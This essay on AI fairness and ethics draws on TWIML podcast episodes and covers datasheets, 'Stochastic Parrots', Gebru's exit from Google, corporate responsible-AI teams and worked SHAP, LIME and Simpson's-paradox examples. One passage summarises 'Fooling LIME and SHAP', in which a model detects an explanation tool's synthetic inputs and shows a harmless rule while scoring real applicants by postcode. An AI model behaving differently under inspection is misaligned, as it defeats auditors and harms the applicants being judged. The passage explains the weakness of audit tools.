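Gebru's best-known remedy is written documentation rather than a mathematical fix. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a datasheet for each dataset, modeled on the sheets that list the operating limits and test results of even simple electronic components. Its questions cover why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and how it will be used, distributed and maintained. They include who paid for the data, whether the people in it consented and could later withdraw, and whether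 there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

The creators should read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. For that reason, Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers. They tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section. They therefore spread those questions across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

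By January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were running internal pilots of datasheets. Gebru and colleagues warned that datasheets are not a complete solution, since nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, and finding a bias often requires information about race or sex that the creators do not have. A datasheet also depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in, and it cannot stop a manager from selling a dataset to the police after reading that it is unsuitable for policing.

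### Birhane and Green

Two guests in early 2020 started from that last difficulty. Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in cognitive science at University College Dublin, wants ethics to begin with the people a technology puts at risk. According to TWIML's *Algorithmic Injustices* (2020), she discussed the "harm of categorization". A prediction that someone is likely to commit a crime or default on a loan is most dangerous to people who are already disadvantaged. She would first ask why those people are more at risk and how to protect them.

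Birhane also objects to the technical assumption that data points are independent and come from one stable distribution. People behave differently at work and at a party, and societies change. Gebru's car paper starts from a similar fact, that a model may be used on data that differs from its training data, and treats this as an engineering problem. Birhane concludes that no model can be the final answer. She told Charrington that the best one can do is "embrace reiteration and revision", and she puts understanding people ahead of predicting their behavior.

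This gives a team an order of priorities but few instructions, and according to the notes, putting it into practice is still very tricky. It is also more convincing for some predictions than for others. Patients usually benefit when a diabetes model's prediction leads to a test, but defendants don't usually benefit when they are kept in jail because of a risk score. In both cases, though, Birhane's starting point would involve the affected people before the developers decide what to predict.

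Ben Green, then a doctoral candidate in applied mathematics at Harvard, criticized well-intentioned AI projects. According to the notes to TWIML's *AI for Social Good* (2020), he finds that such projects lack a grounded definition of "good" and a theory of how they will bring about change. In the abstract of his paper *"Good" isn't good enough*, Green compares the field's approach to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment and can therefore miss a better route. Making a bail score more accurate may be such a step. It improves decisions about whom to detain, but it may also make pretrial detention seem more scientific and harder to abolish.

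One could reply to Green that people in jail today cannot wait for a better theory of change, and that a modest improvement may free some of them. Green's argument allows for such improvements, but computer scientists would have to defend the choice to pursue them as a political one. Goel's single threshold already involves a political choice, because somebody has to decide how many unnecessary detentions are worth one prevented crime, and data cannot determine that number.

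Birhane and Green both reject the idea that better data and tools are enough, and Wallach had also said that some systems should not be built. Birhane would have developers turn to the people at risk for guidance, while Green would have them turn to an explicit argument about politics.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

A language model learns from text to predict which words come next. By 2020 companies were competing to build larger models from ever more text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether such models could be too big. Four names appear on the published paper, but Bender (2022) also credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in slides for a later talk.

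Bender and colleagues argue that a large dataset is not guaranteed to be diverse. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, collected web pages linked from the forum Reddit, and a survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Filters can make the data even less diverse. Deleting every page that contains a word from a list of mostly sexual terms also deletes pages where gay and transgender people discuss their lives. A model trained on the remaining pages will absorb their prejudices, and if the dataset is too large to document, the builders cannot find out which ones. Bender and colleagues therefore advised companies to collect no more data than they could afford to document.

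They cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They also objected to how the harms and benefits are distributed, since people in the Maldives face rising seas while companies build the models mainly for English speakers.

The paper's title comes from its argument about understanding. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model stitches together linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning", and that readers supply the meaning. This makes fluent errors dangerous. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation read smoothly and gave no sign that it was wrong.

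Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell discussed the paper on the podcast in March 2021. Google had dismissed Mitchell, Gebru's co-author, a month earlier, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents. Gebru had left the previous December. According to TWIML, the main priority was still the paper's message. The conversation covered the costs, the bias, the difference between hype and useful systems, and pre-mortems, in which a team imagines, before starting a project, that it has failed and asks why.

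Charrington's choice gave the argument attention that most news coverage had not. It also left out how Google treated the paper, which bears directly on who decides what gets built. He discussed that with Gebru a year later.

### Objections, and how the warnings have aged

Yoav Goldberg, who had co-written *Lipstick on a Pig*, posted a criticism of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in January 2021. He thought the paper was wrong to focus on model size, because small models also absorb prejudice, and that it presented one political view without acknowledging others. He is partly right about size. Smaller models are not automatically fairer, but smaller datasets are easier to inspect, and the paper's advice on documentation depends on that.

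Google researchers led by David Patterson disputed the carbon figure later in 2021, calculating that the training procedure behind it had emitted about 88 times less on Google's own equipment. The estimate for a single run was therefore a poor guide, but total consumption has grown. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would roughly double their consumption by 2030, with AI as the main driver. That total includes ordinary computing as well as language models.

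The warning about undocumented data has held up best. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score AI companies on what they disclose. The 2025 edition found that the average score had fallen since 2024 and that companies were especially secretive about training data.

Bias has become less visible but hasn't disappeared. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported in 2025 that eight models trained to avoid prejudice still linked race with criminality and gender with science in indirect tests. Gonen and Goldberg had found a similar problem in embeddings repaired to reduce bias.

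The argument about understanding has proved less accurate, at least as a forecast. In an interview with Weights & Biases, *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender discussed a thought experiment from her 2020 paper with Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can keep up small talk, but when an islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected the words to things.

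It is now plainly wrong to read this as a limit on what language models can do, as many readers did. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. By then, developers were also rewarding models for correct answers, as well as training them to imitate text. Whether such a model understands in Bender's sense remains a dispute about the word "meaning". Her practical warning that fluent text can persuade people even when it is false does not depend on the answer.

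### Gebru's departure and DAIR

Gebru and Google disagree about how she left in December 2020; she says the company fired her. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) and others that managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, without properly explaining why. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if the company would not meet her conditions she would agree a leaving date after her holiday. Google instead ended her employment at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its record on diversity to an internal group.

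Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the reviewers thought it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google named everyone consulted in the review, and Google accepted her decision.

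Both accounts include Gebru's conditions and her statement that she might leave. They differ on whether this was a resignation, and Google chose the date she left. Dean's complaint about missing research was partly justified, as the carbon figure shows. But authors usually address such a complaint by adding references, and it does not explain why a company would want its employees' names off the paper.

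The notes to Gebru's third TWIML interview, *Daring to DAIR* (2022), use the word "resignated" for her departure from Google. By then she had founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers can work from their own communities instead of moving to a technology hub. She and Charrington discussed how DAIR decides what to study, and whether the power of large companies should make people pessimistic about the ethics teams inside them.

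Gebru's own case supports some pessimism. Her team had the expertise, and she had helped invent the documentation methods that companies were adopting, but neither gave her the authority to publish criticism of a technology that mattered to her employer. One case doesn't show that every internal team is powerless, and companies can point to faults that such teams have fixed. Outside institutes also have sponsors. DAIR started with money from foundations including the Ford Foundation, which interviewed her for *Making AI systems more just with Hilary Pennington and Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2023).

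By July 2025, B The Way Forward had titled an interview with her *Maybe These Systems Shouldn’t Exist*, which puts the position more bluntly than anything in the notes from 2017. But she has not given up computer vision. The resource list for the 2022 episode includes a dataset of satellite images for studying the effects of apartheid on South African neighbourhoods. Its lead author, Raesetje Sefala, grew up in a township, and the dataset marks townships separately because the official census groups them with wealthier suburbs.

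## Company programmes, audits and explanation tools

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist with a doctorate in political science, joined the consultancy Accenture in January 2017 to lead its new responsible-AI practice. She helped clients set up internal programmes of the kind that Gebru came to doubt. According to TWIML's *2020* (2020), the notes to her episode of 8 June 2020, she and Charrington discussed why AI ethics is personal, whether governance has to be authoritarian, how to balance idealism with pragmatism, and where in a company to put the work. The notes do not include her answers, but she addressed most of these questions in other interviews and in a study she co-wrote that month.

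### Chowdhury on ethics inside a company

In SiliconANGLE's *Q&A* (2019), Chowdhury described what she calls "moral outsourcing", in which technologists feel like cogs in a machine and so don't take responsibility for what they build. She wanted companies to give them the power to speak up.

Around 2018, Chowdhury told Joshua New in *5 Q's for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture* that her title used "responsible" rather than "ethical" because it was not her role to tell people what morality is. She started with a client's stated values and asked whether its AI served them. She gave Facebook as an example for TOPBOTS, a website on business uses of AI, saying that if the company exists to help people communicate and connect, it should check whether its algorithms do that.

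This lets employees appeal to values their managers have already endorsed. It works less well when those values don't cover the harm. For example, a lender that promises growth and good customer service can refuse loans to a whole neighbourhood without breaking either promise.

The list of highlights for The Tech Humanist Show's *Episode 2* (2020), streamed about six weeks after the TWIML interview, comes closest to answering the question of authority. Chowdhury spoke there of "constructive dissent", and said she wanted a world in which people make decisions she disagrees with, provided they are fully informed. But she also wanted direction from leadership. She told New that an engineer should not have to decide alone whether an image search for "CEO" should show the world as it is or a better one.

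She told TOPBOTS that nobody would adopt a six-month process for validating a model, so she looked for places in a company's existing development cycle where ethical checks could fit. In one workshop exercise, "break your toy", people design a product, imagine how they would cheat it, and then work out how to fix it. She also wanted companies to complete an impact assessment for each algorithm and keep it, so that staff could consult it if something went wrong.

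Her sales pitch was that brakes help a car go faster, because a driver who can stop is willing to drive at 90 miles an hour. Guillaume Saint-Jacques, who worked on fairness at LinkedIn, made a similar business case in October 2019 on a panel at TWIMLcon, the podcast's conference. He said a very biased product may serve only one population, which eventually limits its growth. Both arguments depend on the harm reaching the company, as it would if job seekers left a website that served them badly. They are weaker for a program that scores defendants' risk, because defendants can't opt out of it.

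### Who should own the work

Chowdhury's own study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), suggests that few employers had accepted the business case. It is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI by themselves, and eleven did it as volunteers outside their official jobs. Interviewees most commonly said that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue, and many had trouble showing what their responsible-AI work had achieved.

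Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure. Some interviewees used that pressure to win arguments, asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" One passed screenshots of bad results around the company to gather support. Another said anyone who raised concerns about unfairness faced the question "Whose job is this?" The researchers found interviewees through personal recommendations, and 21 of the 26 worked in the United States, so the numbers are not representative of the industry as a whole.

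In TWIML's *Responsible AI in Practice with Sarah Bird (Transcript)*, an episode from December 2019, Charrington asked Bird, who managed responsible-AI tools for Microsoft's Azure machine-learning service, whether responsible-AI work belonged in research, product development or compliance. Bird compared it with computer security, which every developer has to think about while specialists handle the hardest problems. Saint-Jacques had made a similar point at TWIMLcon. According to VentureBeat's *How to operationalize AI ethics*, written by the panel's moderator, he said LinkedIn had found that no central team could fix fairness for the whole company with one piece of code.

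If everyone is responsible for fairness, there is a danger that no one in particular will have to work on it. Rakova and colleagues found that work was lost this way when roles were unclear. Bird's solution was to make the duty specific by expecting every developer to know that a model needs a fairness metric, which experts can help choose. A manager can at least check whether a team has chosen a metric, though Deng and colleagues' review shows that the team may not understand it.

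The other panellists wanted to broaden the teams that build products. Rachel Thomas, who ran a centre for data ethics at the University of San Francisco, suggested placing trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abuse of a product, alongside its engineers and designers. Parinaz Sobhani of the investment firm Georgian Partners wanted teams to include people such as sociologists and lawyers. She had once worked with a company whose software detected plagiarism and, as a non-native English speaker, noticed that it might wrongly flag people writing in their second language. Her example supports Cissé's claim about diverse teams, although it is only one case.

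Thomas also recommended "ethical risk sweeps", regular meetings at which a team reviews what could go wrong. She thought checklists were useful reminders as long as nobody assumed that completing one was enough. Saint-Jacques worried that checklists create false confidence, and said LinkedIn keeps monitoring its systems after release for that reason. In 2022 Charrington gave Moehring similar advice, calling a deployed model an ongoing investment. He listed several start-ups that sell monitoring software. One of them appears in the transcript as "Parody", probably a mishearing of Parity, an auditing company that Chowdhury had founded.

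Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several of the 13 groups proposed a much stronger measure, a veto over AI systems that would override all other considerations. People at many levels would hold it, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees and board members. The veto would let them act on Wallach's point that some systems should not be built. It would also let one cautious committee permanently block a useful product, so the question about authoritarian governance is fair.

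### Executive backing

Charrington's advice to Moehring's business audience was more conventional. He said a company should first define what fairness means for its own organisation, work and users, and then adopt principles to govern its use of AI. Its teams should be interdisciplinary and share a vocabulary, since even "customer" can mean different things in two computer systems. When Moehring summed this up, Charrington said she had left out strong support from executives, without which the teams "don't have teeth".

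Charrington's good example was Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee, which brings together researchers and senior leaders and has the chief executive's authority behind it. He described how it handled software that can read text aloud in the voice of anyone it has been trained on. The committee could refuse a general release and let only particular customers use the software for particular purposes. Without naming any company, he said that ethics teams elsewhere had lacked such support, and that when they pushed back against the machine, "the machine chewed them up".

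The voice example shows why the committee's authority matters. Limiting sales costs money, and an adviser without power could only have recommended it. But as Charrington described it, the committee was made up of the company's own people, so anyone whose voice a customer might copy had to rely on them to think of the risk.

Chowdhury's next corporate job shows how such support can disappear when a company's executives change. According to ISC2's *Rumman Chowdhury*, a conference biography, she founded Parity AI after leaving Accenture and then became director of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. The team audited the company's own image-cropping algorithm after complaints that it favoured white faces. She discussed the audit on a *Harvard Business Review* podcast (2021). Twitter disbanded the team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Because the company had just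 changed owners, the team's closure is poor evidence about the quality of its work.

Chowdhury later co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to the CNAS page *Dr. Rumman Chowdhury*, it runs public exercises in which people try to make AI systems fail, and contests that reward them for finding bias. New management at a technology company cannot close such an organisation, though it can deny the organisation access to the company's systems.

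### How an explanation tool scores a decision

Bird's episode was mainly about software, including InterpretML, a free toolkit that Microsoft had released. Developers can use it to build a "glass-box" model, such as a short decision tree, whose workings people can read. For a "black-box" model that is too complicated to read, the toolkit estimates how much each input contributed to a result. Bird mentioned two common methods for this, SHAP and LIME.

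SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves those who score at least 45. One applicant has a good income but lives in a poor district, and the model scores her 36. The table shows the average score the model would give her if it had only some of the facts about her.

| What the model knows | Average score |
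|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Postcode only | 30 |
| Income and postcode | 36 |

The effect of her income depends on when the model learns it. If it learns her income first, the score rises by 10, from 50 to 60. If it already knows her postcode, her income adds only 6, from 30 to 36. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

income = (10 + 6) / 2 = +8

postcode = (−20 − 24) / 2 = −22

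The two contributions add up to −14, the difference between the average score of 50 and her score of 36. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so the software usually estimates the result or uses a shortcut.

LIME instead makes many small changes to the inputs, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. Chowdhury explained its purpose to TOPBOTS using the example of a doctor who diagnoses cancer with a neural network. The patient will want a better reason for the diagnosis than the AI's output.

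### What the scores cannot prove

A score of −22 for postcode means that the postcode lowered this model's output. It does not show that living in the district makes people default, or whether the lender is discriminating. If the district is mostly Black, the postcode may be a proxy for race, but race receives no score because it is not an input.

The numbers also depend on the comparison group. The calculation above compares the applicant with all applicants, who average 50. If the lender compares her only with people from her own district, who average 30, her postcode contributes nothing and her income contributes +6. Both calculations are correct for the same model, so a lender could hide the role of the postcode by publishing only the second one.

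A dishonest company can go further and design a model to produce misleading explanations. TWIML devoted a panel, the Model Explainability Forum, to such problems in August 2020. The reading list in TWIML (2020) includes *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, in which Dylan Slack and colleagues exploit the artificial inputs that these methods feed to a model. These inputs often don't resemble data from real people, so a lender could build a model that detects them and applies a harmless rule, but assesses real applicants by postcode. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule.

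The panel also discussed counterfactual explanations, which show people what would have changed the result. The applicant might learn that a higher income would have raised her score to 45. That is more useful to her than a list of contributions, but it is only accurate if she can raise her income without changing anything else. If the model also counts years with the same employer, moving to a better-paid job could lower her score.

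The panel also discussed who an explanation is for. Andrus, Bhatt and Xiang (2020), writing for the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group, reported that most explanation tools in use helped engineers debug models and did not serve the people affected. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Interpretability Toolkit* presents its software as suitable for both groups. An engineer who sees −22 for postcode can investigate the data, but the applicant can do little with the number unless she has a right to challenge the decision.

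Charrington pressed Bird on two of these weaknesses. He saw a "catch 22" in that people need tools to understand their models, but the tools encourage them to think less about what lies underneath. Bird completely agreed, and said Microsoft had therefore designed its dashboard to help people explore a model and avoided giving a verdict, because people would rely on a green light and move on.

He also cited Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist and earlier guest, who holds that nobody should use black-box models for decisions about a person's life or liberty. He asked whether Microsoft's tools encouraged that use. Bird replied that the industry had not settled the matter and that thorough testing might also make a model safe, since engineers have built safety-critical systems from technologies they do not fully understand.

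Her comparison works better for machine parts than for court decisions. Tests can show how often a part fails, but a defendant also has an interest in knowing why the court detained him, which a low average error rate does not explain. Testing would also miss the fault in Charrington's recruiting model. A glass-box version would copy the recruiters' bias too, but a reader could at least see which inputs it penalised.

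### Tools that compare groups

At the same conference, Microsoft announced Fairlearn, a toolkit that compares a model's accuracy and outcomes across groups. It is named after the fair-classification method Wallach had described on the show ten months earlier. Bird acknowledged that the user has to pick the metric and the groups, and that a model that treats men and women similarly may still treat older and younger people very differently. She advised teams to ask lawyers and other experts what fairness means in their field before looking at any metrics.

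Accenture's fairness tool, which Chowdhury had helped develop by 2018, shows why that order is sensible. It revealed links between a sensitive characteristic such as gender and the other inputs, and let users equalise groups' false positive rates and see the trade-offs. Chowdhury called this "predictive parity", but researchers normally use that name for a different test, which checks whether a positive prediction is equally reliable for each group. As in the COMPAS dispute, a model can pass one test and fail the other. Two companies could therefore both report "predictive parity" but mean incompatible things by it.

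Even a correctly named comparison can mislead if it combines the wrong people. Sarah Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Rhode Island, discussed a tool for finding such cases in TWIML's *Towards a Systems-Level Approach to Fair ML with Sarah Brown* (2021). The tool, Wiggum, searches a dataset for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the total. These invented loan figures show how it happens:

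| Loan size | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Large | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All loans | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The bank approves women more often than men for each size of loan but much less often overall, because most of the women applied for large loans, which it usually refuses. If applicants chose the size freely, the separate rates are the better guide to how the bank treats them. If its staff steered women towards large loans, that discrimination shows up only in the overall rates.

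The software cannot distinguish between these explanations. The abstract of Brown's talk *Wiggum* presents the tool as a way for human experts to carry out informal audits. It detects several forms of the paradox and ranks them, which matters because a dataset with many columns will contain some reversals by chance. It also needs the relevant column, so the product teams in the Holstein study that did not know their users' race could not have used it to find a racial reversal.

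Many organisations have even less to work with because they buy their AI from outside suppliers. In October 2020 Chowdhury and the sociologist Mona Sloane told Radical AI (2020) that they were studying how governments choose suppliers, which did not usually involve asking about responsible use. New Orleans had used predictive policing software for six years without the city council's knowledge. The supplier had given it to the mayor's office for free, so the council did not learn of it through the usual purchasing checks, which were weak anyway.

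### Microsoft as sponsor

Microsoft paid for the series that featured Bird and the one that featured Wallach, and Charrington disclosed this at the start of both episodes. Before Wallach's interview, he told listeners that Microsoft was "committed to ensuring the responsible development and use of AI". Before Bird's interview, he praised Azure's machine-learning services, and she then explained new tools for them.

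Charrington clearly disclosed the sponsorship, but he vouched for his sponsor's responsibility just before interviewing one of its employees on that subject, so a listener still could not easily separate the advertisement from the journalism. He also held up Microsoft as a model of good governance when he spoke to Moehring in 2022. The Women in Tech Show had a similar arrangement for *Microsoft Build* (2023), a Microsoft-sponsored interview with Bird about responsible AI.

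Sponsored episodes still included criticism of the technology. Wallach said that some systems should not be built and that fairness metrics measure only parity. Bird said that AI ethics was not a solved problem, and Charrington challenged the product she had come to present by asking about shortcuts and black boxes. Outside the Microsoft series, Charrington discussed "fairwashing", or making an unfair system look fair, with Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University in *“Fairwashing” and the Folly of ML Solutionism with Zachary Lipton*.

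The two interviews contain little criticism of the sponsor. Wallach named Amazon when she described the abandoned hiring tool. When she cited Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, she spoke only of "commercial gender classification systems", although Microsoft's was one of the three they tested.
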